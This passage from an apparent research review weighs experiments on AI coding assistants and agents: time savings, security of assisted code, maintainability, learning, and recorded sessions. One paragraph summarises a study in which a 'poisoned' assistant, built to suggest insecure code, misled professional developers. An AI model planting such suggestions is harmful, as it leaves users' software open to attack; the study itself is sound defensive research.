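Peng and colleagues found a far larger effect. In their experiment, 35 of the 45 freelancers with Copilot finished the task, as did 35 of the 50 without it. The finishers took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, or 55.8% less time. The paper calls this "55.8% faster", but it is a speed-up factor of 2.26. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, which is a factor of about 1.3 to 9. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that Copilot helped on this task, but a rather poor estimate of how much.

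Four finishers took more than 300 minutes, and all four were in the group without Copilot. Peng and colleagues report that their result holds up without these four. Removing them does make the effect smaller, lowering the average time without Copilot to at most 143 minutes and the time saved to at most about 50%.

The pay scale may have made the slowest freelancers take longer. A freelancer earned $160 for finishing within 30 minutes, $80 for finishing in 61 to 90, and $20 for anything over 150. After 150 minutes, freelancers could not earn more by hurrying. The clock also ran without a break, so a meal or a phone call would have counted as programming time. Chance should spread such interruptions evenly between the groups, but a group that needs longer has more time for them to happen.

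The averages also cover only the people who finished, who made up 78% of the Copilot group and 70% of the other. That difference could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 11 percentage points in favour of working without Copilot to 25 in favour of having it. If Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish, their slow times raised the Copilot group's average, and the true time saving was larger than measured.

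Peng and colleagues also estimated that the time saved was about 8 minutes smaller for each extra year of experience and about 12 minutes larger for each extra hour of programming per day. The result for experience falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it fits the simple reasoning that people who are slower by hand have more time to save. Both estimates are tentative because they come from only 70 people and a calculation that included several other traits. Two of the four researchers worked at GitHub, which sells Copilot, and a third worked at its parent company, Microsoft.

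Later experiments inside companies found smaller time savings. *Dear Diary* (2024) describes a test at ANZ Bank in which programmers with Copilot spent about 42% less time on set programming tasks. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis and colleagues randomly assigned 96 full-time Google engineers to do a complex task of the kind found in a large company, with or without three AI features built into Google's own tools. The engineers with AI took about 21% less time.

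That estimate adjusts for other factors that affect speed, which reduces the effect of chance differences between the two groups of engineers. But Paradis and colleagues describe their confidence interval as large and warn against assuming that the result would hold for other tools or at other times. As in Peng's experiment, engineers who spent more hours a day coding seemed to gain more from AI, but here the pattern was not statistically significant.

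Google's estimate of 21% is the lower end of the confidence interval around Peng's 55.8%, so the two results hardly contradict each other. The experiments also differed in task, tool, pay and participants. Google studied its own engineers, while Peng studied freelancers, mostly from India and Pakistan, with a median yearly income of $10,000 to $19,000. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

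### Experiments with agents

Coding agents make laboratory experiments harder to run, because participants have more to learn and their working time no longer equals the elapsed time.

In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues compared a coding agent with a copilot, their word for an assistant that offers completions and chat, among developers who already used copilots regularly. The agent completed some tasks that the participants might not have managed otherwise, and it required less effort from them. But participants often didn't understand what the agent was doing or why, so the researchers advise against adopting existing agents immediately. They recommend that developers of agents make them more transparent, strike the right balance on when they act without being asked, and make better use of human effort.

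The study compared two assistants, so it shows how an agent differs from a copilot but not whether either is better than working by hand. The choice of participants probably put the agent at a disadvantage, because they already used copilots all the time. The agents of 2025 are now well out of date, which probably affects the comparisons of output more than the complaints about understanding. A stronger model doesn't by itself make it easier to follow what an agent did while the developer wasn't watching.

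*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) compared 62 participants who worked with AI and 14 who worked without it on timed tasks in Java and Python that involved databases and requests to other programs. The AI group completed more of every part of the tasks. Results were worse in Java than in Python, which the researchers attributed to environment setup and multi-step database operations. The AI group rated their own performance higher and reported less time pressure, effort and frustration, but found the tasks slightly more mentally demanding.

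The group without AI was much smaller than the AI group. It had only 14 people, so two unusually weak or strong programmers could shift its completion rate by 14 percentage points. The AI condition was also loosely defined. Its members used an average of 1.37 assistants each, and only 12 used Copilot inside their editor. This is closer to how people work today than giving everyone the same tool, but it means that the result can't be attributed to any particular assistant.

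### What one task can tell

Critics of these experiments object mainly that the tasks are short and self-contained. The tasks tend to resemble exercises that a model has seen many times in training, and they require no knowledge of an existing program. Readers can check this objection against Peng's experiment because the paper prints the whole task.

Participants had to write what the instructions called a "toy" web server. The program took the text of a request for a file and returned text containing either the file or the right error code, such as 404 if the file didn't exist. It didn't have to use a network. Web servers are among the most common programming exercises.

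The task, writing a web server, favored Copilot on every factor that determines whether a suggestion saves time. The model has seen many similar programs, so the chance p that its code is right is higher. Prompting took almost no effort, because the file in which participants wrote their code already contained the full specification, and Copilot bases its suggestions on the surrounding text. Twelve ready-made tests made checking quick. Writing the code by hand is slower for a freelancer who hasn't written a web server lately and has to look up the format of requests and responses.

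The developer in the earlier example needs 30 minutes to do a task by hand and 25 to repair bad code. On a task like Peng's, asking the assistant might take 1 minute and checking its code 2, and the code might be right eight times in ten. The average time with the assistant would then be 1 + 2 + 0.2 × 25 = 8 minutes, or 73% less. In the same example, an expert working on a familiar program took 17% longer with AI, so two experiments can differ by that much even if both were done correctly.

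Confidence intervals also don't cover the choice of task. Peng's interval reflects how the result might have varied with other freelancers, but not with another task, because all 95 did the same one. Adding a thousand freelancers would narrow the interval without reducing the uncertainty about tasks. As *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* points out, controlled comparisons of programming with and without AI have used few tasks: one in Peng's experiment, two in another with 69 participants, most of them students, and three in that of Vaithilingam and colleagues. In RealHumanEval, which used 17, the assistants saved time on some kinds of task and slowed programmers down on another, so a study of only one kind could have found either a large saving or a loss.

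The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) found that every later extension to a broader population showed a smaller gain than the 55.8% GitHub had published. That figure, from one short exercise, became the most repeated productivity number in the literature the review covered. The later results could be lower because the original task was favourable, or because the first result was partly luck, since the results that become famous are usually the high ones.

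Simple tasks don't guarantee a large saving of time. The tasks used by Xu and by Vaithilingam and colleagues were just as short and self-contained, but neither experiment found a reliable gain. A weak tool doesn't save time even on tasks that suit it. Some features of the laboratory also work against the assistant. Participants are often new to it, and a strict time limit can end the session before they benefit from the time spent learning.

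Controlled experiments also have considerable advantages. When developers do their own work, no two tasks are the same, so researchers need hundreds of tasks to average out the differences, and they have to trust the developers' own reports of time or watch them work. With a fixed task, researchers can use the same test to check whether each developer has finished. A finding of no speedup is also more informative, because an assistant that doesn't help with a toy web server is unlikely to help with a large, old, undocumented program. Some real work, such as one-off scripts, prototypes, and first attempts in an unfamiliar language, resembles laboratory tasks, and Peng's result may be about right for it.

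Experiments with fixed tasks can't capture how people change what they work on once they have an assistant. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) separates three kinds of gain: on the tasks people did before, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of what they produce. These can differ greatly. Suppose a developer starts using an agent to make small charts of the team's open bugs, which take one hour each instead of the ten they would take by hand. The developer never made such charts before, presumably because they weren't worth ten hours, so the team gains much less than nine hours of value from each. An experimenter who picks this task will still report a tenfold speed-up.

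I think the fairest use of a laboratory result is therefore as an answer about a kind of task, with the kind stated.

### Comparing one model with the next

Developers willing to work without AI are becoming hard to find. METR (2026) thinks that its later trial, in which developers had to do some tasks without AI, probably missed the most active users of the tools because they expected too much benefit from them to give them up. Developers who do agree to work without AI may also be out of practice. *Cyborg evals*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that engineers used to AI are now much slower without it than engineers were before such tools existed, and gives the hypothetical example of a task that took people eight hours in 2024 and takes them 20 without AI today.

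Suppose a task takes an engineer five hours with AI. Without AI, it would have taken eight hours in 2024 and would take 20 today because engineers are out of practice. The speed-up factor is then 1.6 against the 2024 baseline and 4 against today's. The factor of 1.6 measures how much faster programmers have become since 2024, while the factor of 4 is more relevant to a company thinking of cancelling its subscriptions next month, since its staff would need 20 hours for the task, at least until they got back into practice.

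Another LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes estimating how long tasks would take without AI instead of timing a control group. Researchers would collect about 50 tasks, such as writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which might have taken an unaided programmer 80 hours in 2022. They would then time people doing the tasks with the latest agent, and repeat this for each new model with the engineers swapped around. At an hour per task, the post estimates the cost at around $10,000 per model. The results depend on the accuracy of the estimates. If the interpreter would really have taken 40 hours, the speed-up factor is half as large, and more careful timing would not reveal the error.

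METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 30 November 2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had no group working without AI. All participants had the same task, speeding up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further on new data), and each had eight hours of active human time.

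Such a task has no natural end point, because a script can nearly always run a little faster. Bravansky and Mahamud therefore measured how long people with Fable 5 took to match the result that people with Opus 4.6 had reached after eight hours. They took about 4.4 hours of active work, which is 45% less time, or a speed-up factor of 1.8.

The design solves some of the problems above. Nobody has to work without AI, so keen users have no reason to stay away, and both groups have a tool they can be enthusiastic about. Counting only active human time also avoids the question of how to count the hours in which an agent works alone. The note describes a pilot, though, and METR reviews its notes less than its research papers.

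The factor of 1.8 compares people using Fable 5 with people using Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure how much either model speeds people up relative to working without AI. If people using Opus 4.6 were three times as fast on this task as people without AI, people using Fable 5 would be about 5.4 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed people to 0.8 times their speed without AI, the factor for Fable 5 would be only about 1.4. The comparison also can't show how much of the work the human contributed, because people worked with a model in both groups.

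The factor also depends on the script runtime at which the researchers compare the groups. Suppose the script initially takes 60 minutes to run and people with Opus 4.6 get it down to 20. Both groups might reach 40 minutes within the first hour of work by making the same obvious changes, so the factor at that runtime would be close to 1. People with Fable 5 might go on to reach 10 minutes, which the other group never does in eight hours of work, so the researchers could not calculate a factor at that runtime.

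The objection about task choice also applies here. A participant can run the script, see the time and try again, and an agent can do the same without help. Most development work has no such immediate score. The gain was 1.8 on this task, but it could be much smaller on work where a person has to read the code and judge its quality.

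## Laboratory experiments on errors, security, maintenance and learning

Peng and colleagues timed developers until their programs passed a set of tests, but passing tests doesn't show whether code is secure, easy to change or understood by the person who wrote it. Researchers have examined these qualities by having experts read the finished programs, asking a second developer to change them, and testing how well the original developers understood their own code.

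### Security

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program. It usually has no effect in normal use, so a developer who runs the code sees nothing wrong. Security is therefore a good test of whether assistants mislead their users.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people up to two hours to solve short programming tasks and told them the tasks were security-related. Two thirds were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% wrote code professionally. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant based on Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. The other 14 worked without it, and everyone could search the web. Two raters graded each answer separately for correctness and for security. Both groups did poorly, but the assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks that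 counted.

| Task | Fully secure answers with the assistant (33 people) | Fully secure answers without it (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The folder task shows how this happens. The function had to open files in the folder "/safedir" and refuse all others. The assistant often wrote code that only checked whether the file's address began with "/safedir". But two dots in an address mean "go up one folder", so "/safedir/../secrets" passes the check and leads to "/secrets". The function still passes simple tests, because it opens every permitted file and refuses ordinary addresses in other folders. People who got this right usually already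 knew to work out the full address first, or learned to while searching the web.

On every task, participants with the assistant rated their code as more secure, on average, than participants without it rated theirs. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the assisted participants rated its security at 3.5 on average and the others at 2.0. Participants who trusted the assistant more also tended to do worse. On the folder task, those with insecure answers rated their trust in it at 4.0, and those with secure answers at 1.5. Developers can also overestimate how much time an assistant saves them, but timing the work can correct that belief, while a missing check on file paths may go unnoticed for years.

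The experiment is small, and its results are weaker than its title suggests. In the signing task, the 3% and 21% represent one person out of 33 and three out of 14. After adjusting for experience and for testing several tasks, the researchers found no statistically significant difference on any single task. For all five tasks together, a difference this large would arise by chance nearly 6% of the time if the assistant had no effect, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain.

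Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Lost at C*. They gave computer science students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C with 11 functions, and a random half received autocomplete suggestions from a smaller Codex model. Fifty-eight students handed in code that the researchers could analyse. Three of the researchers spent 66 person-hours reading every submission together and marking each security weakness, without knowing which students had the assistant.

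With so few students, an ordinary test might find no significant difference even if the assistant did harm. Sandoval and colleagues therefore used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit. They set the limit at 10% more severe weaknesses per line of code than in the group without the assistant. For functions that compiled (that is, could be turned into a runnable program), they were able to rule out a larger increase. For functions that also passed the basic tests, the result narrowly missed the threshold for ruling it out, although the assisted group averaged 22% fewer severe weaknesses per line. The researchers acknowledge that the 10% limit is a value judgement, and a bank might choose a stricter one.

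Counting weaknesses per line also favours the assisted group because it wrote longer code. The assisted students had 2.21 severe weaknesses per compiling function and the others had 2.09, a difference of about 6%. In total, the assisted students had 451 severe weaknesses and the others had 290, mainly because the assisted students got 204 functions to compile and the others got 139. If people write more code with an assistant, the number of weaknesses will rise even if the rate stays the same.

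### Why the two results differ

The participants probably don't explain the difference, since both groups were mostly students. The strength of the model probably doesn't either, because the experiment with the worse outcome used the stronger model.

The tasks Perry and colleagues set are a better explanation, because security in most of them depended on one or two choices, such as which encryption library to use. The assistant often used a library whose documentation warns that it is insecure. Participants without the assistant had to look up a method, so they had a chance of seeing the warning.

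In C, the programmer manages the computer's memory by hand, and weaknesses come from many small omissions, such as copying a text without checking that it fits into the space reserved for it. The students made these mistakes about as often as the assistant did. In the assisted group, people typed 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the weaknesses. The one C task set by Perry and colleagues also showed no clear harm from the assistant. The two studies' results are compatible if assistants reduce security mainly where programmers would otherwise have looked something up. The time allowed may also matter, since two weeks leave more room for checking than two hours.

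Both of those experiments used models from the early days of Copilot. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, tested Google's Gemini with 159 developers recruited through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The participants built a small Python website where users register, log in and keep a list of links. A third of them worked without AI, a third with the free version of Gemini and a third with the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security but did not say that the study was about AI, because somebody in a trial run had dropped out on learning that they would have to work without it. Two researchers checked each website for five common problems and gave one point for each problem the developer had avoided.

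Among the 138 people whose websites worked, the average score out of five was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant, but they were in the opposite direction from the Codex result. About 19% of the websites made with AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those made without it. Other problems were about as common with AI as without it. About 95% of the websites, with or without AI, allowed another site to trick a logged-in user's browser into sending commands, such as one to delete a link. Gemini may have helped only with the best-known precautions, and developers may not have thought of the others. The three groups took about the same time.

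The comparison has two weak points. Jost and colleagues excluded 30 people for breaking the rules on AI use, including seven who used AI in the group that was supposed to work without it, which may have made the groups less comparable. The security scores also leave out websites that didn't work, which were most common with free Gemini. The study is the most recent of the three, but Google launched the paid version in 2024, so the results don't cover the agents of late 2026.

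### Counting over-reliance

The worry is that an assistant will lead a developer into a mistake. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong suggestion that one would have rejected unaided. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a review of research on assistants built into code editors, defines it more loosely as accepting output without enough checking. It also describes under-reliance, in which developers reject correct code.

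Over-reliance is hard to measure because it requires knowing how developers would have done unaided. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed developers, and 99.1% of respondents said they had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Only 25.0% said they read every line of AI code thoroughly before running it. Developers also write subtle bugs by themselves, so the 99.1% figure doesn't measure how many bugs the assistants caused.

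Researchers can measure how often an assistant's faulty suggestions mislead programmers by planting errors in them. Suppose 200 programmers have to write a function that searches a database. A random half use an assistant rigged to suggest code with a known vulnerability, and the other half work by hand. If 45 of the 100 with the assistant submit code with the vulnerability, and 20 of the 100 working by hand do too, the rigged suggestion misled about 25 people in 100, because about 20 of the 45 would have made the same mistake anyway.

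The assistant also has to make some correct suggestions, since a programmer who rejected everything would never accept a planted error. A programmer who accepts 90% of the correct suggestions and 20% of the wrong ones is checking well, while one who accepts 90% of both either isn't checking or can't tell the difference. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), automation researchers call the goal calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability justifies.

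The proportion of suggestions with planted errors also matters. If half are wrong, participants soon become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work, but if only one in fifty is wrong, the experiment needs a great many suggestions to produce a useful measurement.

Jost and colleagues summarise an experiment by Oh and colleagues with 30 professional developers. Those using a "poisoned" tool, made to suggest insecure code, were more likely to write insecure code. This is direct evidence that bad suggestions can mislead professionals, though 30 people are too few to estimate how often this happens.

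Sandoval and colleagues traced a bug they hadn't planted through their records. The program stores the memory address of a product's name instead of a copy of the name, so the list breaks if the program later reuses that memory. Of the 24 students whose code contained the bug, 17 first saw it in a suggestion and seven wrote it themselves before the assistant suggested it. One student saw it in 69 suggestions, accepted five of them and left four instances in the finished program. The students who accepted the largest number of buggy suggestions also ended up with the most bugs. These counts don't establish which students would have made the mistake anyway, but they show one way errors can spread. An assistant bases its suggestions on the code already in the file, so it may repeat a student's own bug in the next function.

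Experiments with AI tools that support decisions outside programming give some idea of what increases or reduces over-reliance. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* reports that people rely on an AI more when its output is harder to check. Explanations can make them rely on it more whether or not it is right. Making people work on the problem before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, but the extra effort uses up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

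### Students as stand-ins for professionals

A common objection to the two Codex experiments is that students are easier to mislead than working developers. Sandoval and colleagues reply that earlier research found no difference between students and experienced developers in security-aware coding, and that their students would soon work in the industry.

Later evidence partly supports the objection. In the Gemini experiment, about five more years of programming experience raised the odds of avoiding a given security problem by 23%. Experience also seems to affect how people use the assistant. In Perry and colleagues' encryption task, participants with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs directly into their code, while those without it copied 22%. In the database task, the figures were 7% and 25%. An experiment with students therefore probably exaggerates how often an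 assistant would mislead a professional working on familiar code.

But professionals often work on unfamiliar code too. One participant who was weak in JavaScript said they had "trusted the machine to know more than I did", and an experienced Java developer who needs a JavaScript function might trust it in the same way. Inexperienced people can also gain more from an assistant. In the Gemini experiment, developers without security experience scored 1.80 without AI and 2.68 with the paid version, while those with security experience scored 1.81 and 2.00. These subgroups had only 19 to 31 people each, so the pattern is tentative. Still, students seem to be reasonable stand-ins for professionals who are new to a language or type of problem, but poor ones for maintainers working on their own projects.

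### Maintenance by a second developer

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these experiments on how easily code can be maintained, and most of its participants were professional developers. One group wrote code with or without AI, and a second group then changed it without AI. Different people made the changes because developers remember why they wrote their code as they did, and may be able to change it faster than a colleague could. The second group worked without AI so that their speed would not depend on an assistant as well as on the code.

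The program was a small Java website for finding recipes. In the first phase, participants made 76 submissions that added a feature to it, 39 of them written with an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor. In the second phase, 75 new participants each extended a randomly assigned submission from the first phase, written by someone they did not know. Professional programmers made 95% of the 151 submissions. Everyone worked remotely on their own computer, and submissions counted only if they passed the tests.

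In the second phase, people who had inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. The confidence interval for this 37-minute difference runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more, so it includes zero. Code quality, scored automatically from 1 to 10, was 8.49 for programs that had started from AI-assisted code and 8.44 for the others. The tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups, and participants in both felt about equally productive.

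Borg and colleagues reported no systematic advantage or disadvantage. They regard the results as evidence against a large effect, but the experiment was too small to support a stronger conclusion. Their plan, published before they collected any data as *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2024), called for 128 people in the second phase. With 75, they had only a 17% chance of detecting a small effect and a 57% chance of detecting a medium one. The recorded times were also imprecise, because nearly half of all participants did not finish in one sitting, and the researchers replaced many of these participants' recorded times with the participants' own estimates.

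Borg and colleagues randomly assigned the code that developers inherited in the second phase, but they did not randomly assign AI use in the first. To discourage people from secretly using AI, they gave the assistant only to developers who already preferred working with one. This group included more Java beginners. Because the groups differed, the researchers adjusted statistically for skill and AI habits. After this adjustment, code that habitual AI users had written with an assistant led to quality scores about 0.1 points higher on the ten-point scale in the second phase.

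Detailed measures of the code were more mixed. Of the people who inherited AI-assisted code, 55% made at least one overly complicated function worse, compared with 31% of the others. But 20% of them also removed such a problem entirely, compared with 9%. The researchers counted many types of problem, so some of these differences will be due to chance. Code size may matter more. AI users added a median of 123 lines, compared with 166 for developers without AI, but four AI submissions added more than 2,000 lines each, including one that added 10,788. No submission without AI added more than 660.

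The experiment covers one change to a program of about 2,500 lines, so it could not detect problems that build up over years. Records from real projects are better evidence for those. The participants used the assistants of late 2024, before agents were common, and today the second developer would probably use an agent too. Several of the researchers work for companies with an interest in the subject, including one that makes the tool that produced the quality score and another that sells AI-accelerated software development.

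### What developers learn

The second group of developers had to understand code that someone else had written, without help. Whether people will still be able to do this depends on what they learn when an assistant writes the code.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 developers, mostly early in their careers. All used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as waiting for many web pages to load. The researchers randomly gave half of them a chat assistant that could see their code and would write a correct solution if asked. Everyone completed two short tasks with Trio and then took a quiz on it without AI.

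The group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%, a statistically significant difference. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not significant. The time saved was small partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The group without it ran into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves, which gave them practice at debugging.

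Quiz scores in the assisted group varied with how participants used the tool. Those who had it write all the code, came to depend on it more and more, or repeatedly asked it to fix errors averaged less than 40%. Participants who asked for explanations along with the code, questioned the assistant about code it had already written, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% or more, close to the group without AI. Those who delegated everything finished fastest, so the assistant did save them time, but they learned less.

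The difference between 50% and 67% is good evidence of an effect because the assistant was assigned at random. The patterns of use are weaker evidence, because participants chose how to use the tool and only a handful followed each pattern. A curious developer who asks about concepts might have scored well in any case. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it doesn't show what participants would remember a month later or whether they would catch up through practice. The assistant could supply correct code, so better models would not by themselves remove the loss.

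Over a longer project, poor understanding and reliance on the assistant may reinforce each other. In focus groups with software engineering students, *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) found that participants who had used AI to create their program at the start later lost their grasp of the code, then depended on AI even more to fix its bugs. Asked how they verified the results, one participant described consulting a second model, which kept giving similar answers. Focus groups can't show how common this is, but in the survey of developers, 93.1% of respondents agreed that AI had at some time solved a problem for them that they then did not understand.

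In Lijo's model of checking, a developer who needs 5 minutes on average to find a fault catches about 80% of faults in eight minutes. If understanding the program less well raised that average to 10 minutes, the developer would catch only about 55%.

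## Recorded sessions of programmers using assistants

Experiments that compare finishing times can show that an assistant saved time, but not how programmers spent the remaining time. To find out, researchers record usually a dozen or two programmers at work and label what they do from moment to moment. Many also ask participants to think aloud, because someone who stares at the screen for ten seconds may be checking a suggestion, planning the next function or thinking about something unrelated.

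### How researchers make and check the labels

For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) recorded 20 people, 15 of them from universities, using the first Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes on tasks such as writing part of a chat program. They began without a list of labels and attached a short note to each relevant moment, for example when a participant highlighted part of a long suggestion to examine it. After eight sessions they saw two patterns in the notes and designed new tasks to test them. They stopped at the twentieth participant, when new recordings no longer surprised them, a point known as saturation. Then they settled on a final list of labels and went through every video again.

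The researchers who proposed this theory also decided when they had enough evidence for it. As a further check, one of them labelled five livestreams by programmers outside the study and found the same patterns, though that researcher already knew what to look for.

A stricter check is to have two people label the same recording separately. Raw agreement can overstate how reliable their labels are. If both label 90% of moments "reading" and 10% "typing", they will agree 82% of the time even if they choose at random, so 91% agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, and would be about 0.5 here. In *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026), two researchers independently labeled a fifth of the video and reached an alpha of 0.80 before dividing up the rest.

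Small studies are good for discovering what programmers do. If one programmer in ten has a habit, a study of 20 has an 88% chance of including somebody with it. Estimating how common the habit is takes far more people. If 9 of 13 developers do something, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all developers who do it runs from about 39% to 91%, and that assumes the 13 are a random sample, which they almost never are. Most of these studies also have nobody working without the assistant, so they can't estimate its average effect on speed.

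### Going faster and exploring

Barke and colleagues found two ways that people used Copilot and called them acceleration and exploration. In acceleration, the programmer already knows the next step and uses Copilot to type it faster. One participant typed the start of a command to send a message and accepted the rest at once. Programmers in this mode check a suggestion by quickly comparing it with the code they have in mind. Long suggestions disrupt them because they have to stop and read. Three participants had switched Copilot off before the study, and all three blamed the distraction.

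In exploration, the programmer doesn't know how to proceed and asks Copilot for a starting point. Comments in plain English made up 57% of participants' prompts in this mode, compared with 13% in acceleration. Participants compared several suggestions, read the code line by line, looked up documentation and kept imperfect code to edit later. Some trusted a command more because it appeared in several suggestions, although all of them came from the same model.

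The distinction helps explain why one assistant can save time on one task and lose it on another. In acceleration, checking takes almost no time, but the assistant saves little besides typing. In exploration, it can save a long search, but the programmer is less able to notice a mistake. One participant accepted code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The participant couldn't find the cause, spent a long time adding unrelated code and never finished the task.

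Participants spent a total of 248.6 minutes exploring and 104.7 minutes accelerating. That ratio is weak evidence about ordinary work because it depended heavily on the tasks. Two of the four tasks involved unfamiliar libraries, and the researchers designed part of one task to make people explore.

### Where the minutes go

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had programmers label their own recordings. Twenty-one people from the researchers' organisation spent up to 20 minutes on a task with Copilot. Immediately afterwards, they watched the video and assigned one of 12 states to each stretch between two Copilot events, such as a suggestion appearing and the programmer accepting it. Participants know better than an observer what they were thinking, but two people may use the same label differently.

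Programmers spent the most time checking suggestions, which took 22.4% of the average session, compared with 14% for writing new code. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%. All the activities that exist only because of Copilot, including writing prompts and waiting, took 51.5%.

With an assistant, checking code can replace typing it. One participant had to find the two most closely related columns in a data table. The participant first asked Copilot for the position of the highest correlation, excluding values of 1, but its code returned the highest values instead of their positions. The participant rejected it, asked again with "print the two features most correlated", and accepted the result. These requests are real, but the times below and what happens after the participant accepts the code are invented.

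| Seconds | What the programmer does | State |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Types the first request | Writing a prompt |
| 2 | Waits | Waiting |
| 8 | Reads the code, sees the mistake and rejects it | Checking |
| 8 | Types the second request | Writing a prompt |
| 2 | Waits | Waiting |
| 3 | Glances at the code and accepts it, to look properly later | Deferring the check |
| 15 | Reads the line and runs it, and finds every column paired with itself | Checking and testing |
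| 10 | Changes the code to ignore those pairs | Editing the suggestion |

The accepted code would make the error in the last two rows on an ordinary table of correlations, because every column correlates perfectly with itself, so the highest value is always 1, and the second request no longer excluded these self-correlations. The accepted line has 40 characters, which take about eight seconds to type. The programmer spends 26 of the 60 seconds checking and 20 writing requests. Somebody who remembered the command would have been quicker typing it by hand, but somebody who needed two minutes to look it up would have saved about a minute by using the assistant.

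When programmers accepted a Copilot suggestion to check later, an average of 3.25 seconds passed between the suggestion and its acceptance, which is the only time Copilot's own log would show. The average rose to 15.21 seconds once Mozannar and colleagues counted the checking done afterwards. The programmers later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Putting off the check is sometimes unavoidable, because Copilot often wrote a program one line at a time, and a line might refer to a function that Copilot had not yet suggested.

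These findings don't show that Copilot slowed anybody down, because without it the same people might have spent the time typing or searching the web. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* has recordings of developers working with AI allowed and with it disallowed. When allowed to use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing.

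### Directing an agent

A programmer using a coding agent mainly describes tasks, watches the agent work and judges the result. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 professionals with 3 to 25 years of experience for 45 minutes each as they used agents on tasks they chose themselves. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means trusting an agent's code without carefully reviewing it.

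The participants planned before delegating work to the agent. Of the 11 who were building something new, eight wrote the plan themselves, and the other three either revised the agent's draft or had the agent polish their own. Two of the plans had more than 70 steps, but the participants using them never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Across all participants, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt.

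Nine of the 13 programmers, all working in their own area of expertise, reviewed every change. Four of them then fixed problems by hand, partly to avoid explaining everything to the agent again. Three others, working in unfamiliar areas, did not necessarily read the code, but watched the agent's decisions and tried out the program. People using the first Copilot, by contrast, read more carefully in unfamiliar areas. This difference is based on only three people, but an agent makes it easy to skip reading the code because it produces a program that can be run straight away.

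Thirteen sessions are not enough to support the claim in the study's title. The researchers recruited 12 of the participants through their own networks, and developers may review code more thoroughly when two researchers are watching. Testing developers afterwards gives better evidence of whether they understand what they deliver.

In a study that Qiao and colleagues ran in March 2026, ten experienced developers used Copilot's agent, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, to add features to an unfamiliar program of about 67,000 lines. They had up to two hours and 15 minutes, and 136 automated tests measured their progress. The researchers then asked the developers to explain how they had worked and how their solutions functioned.

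Four participants did well on both tests passed and understanding. They watched the agent work for about a quarter of the session and had source code open for only 1.5% of it, so they presumably followed the agent's edits as they appeared. Another participant passed 112 tests but scored zero out of 14 for understanding, and said, "I didn't really look at any files." One more passed only 31 tests yet explained the work well. Test results and understanding didn't match for these two participants, but two cases are too few to show how often that happens.

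Developers who often asked the agent to check its own work tended to test less themselves. With ten participants, however, one person's behavior can create an apparent pattern. For example, the high performers spent 5.5 percentage points more of the session watching the agent than the low performers did, but leaving out one developer reduces the gap to 1.1 points.

### Transcripts of real work

Agents log every request and action, so researchers can study thousands of sessions without observing them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs along with their code. The agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines in 41% of sessions, and the developer wrote all of them in 25%. The researchers call the first kind of session vibe coding, and its share rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over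 half in recent months.

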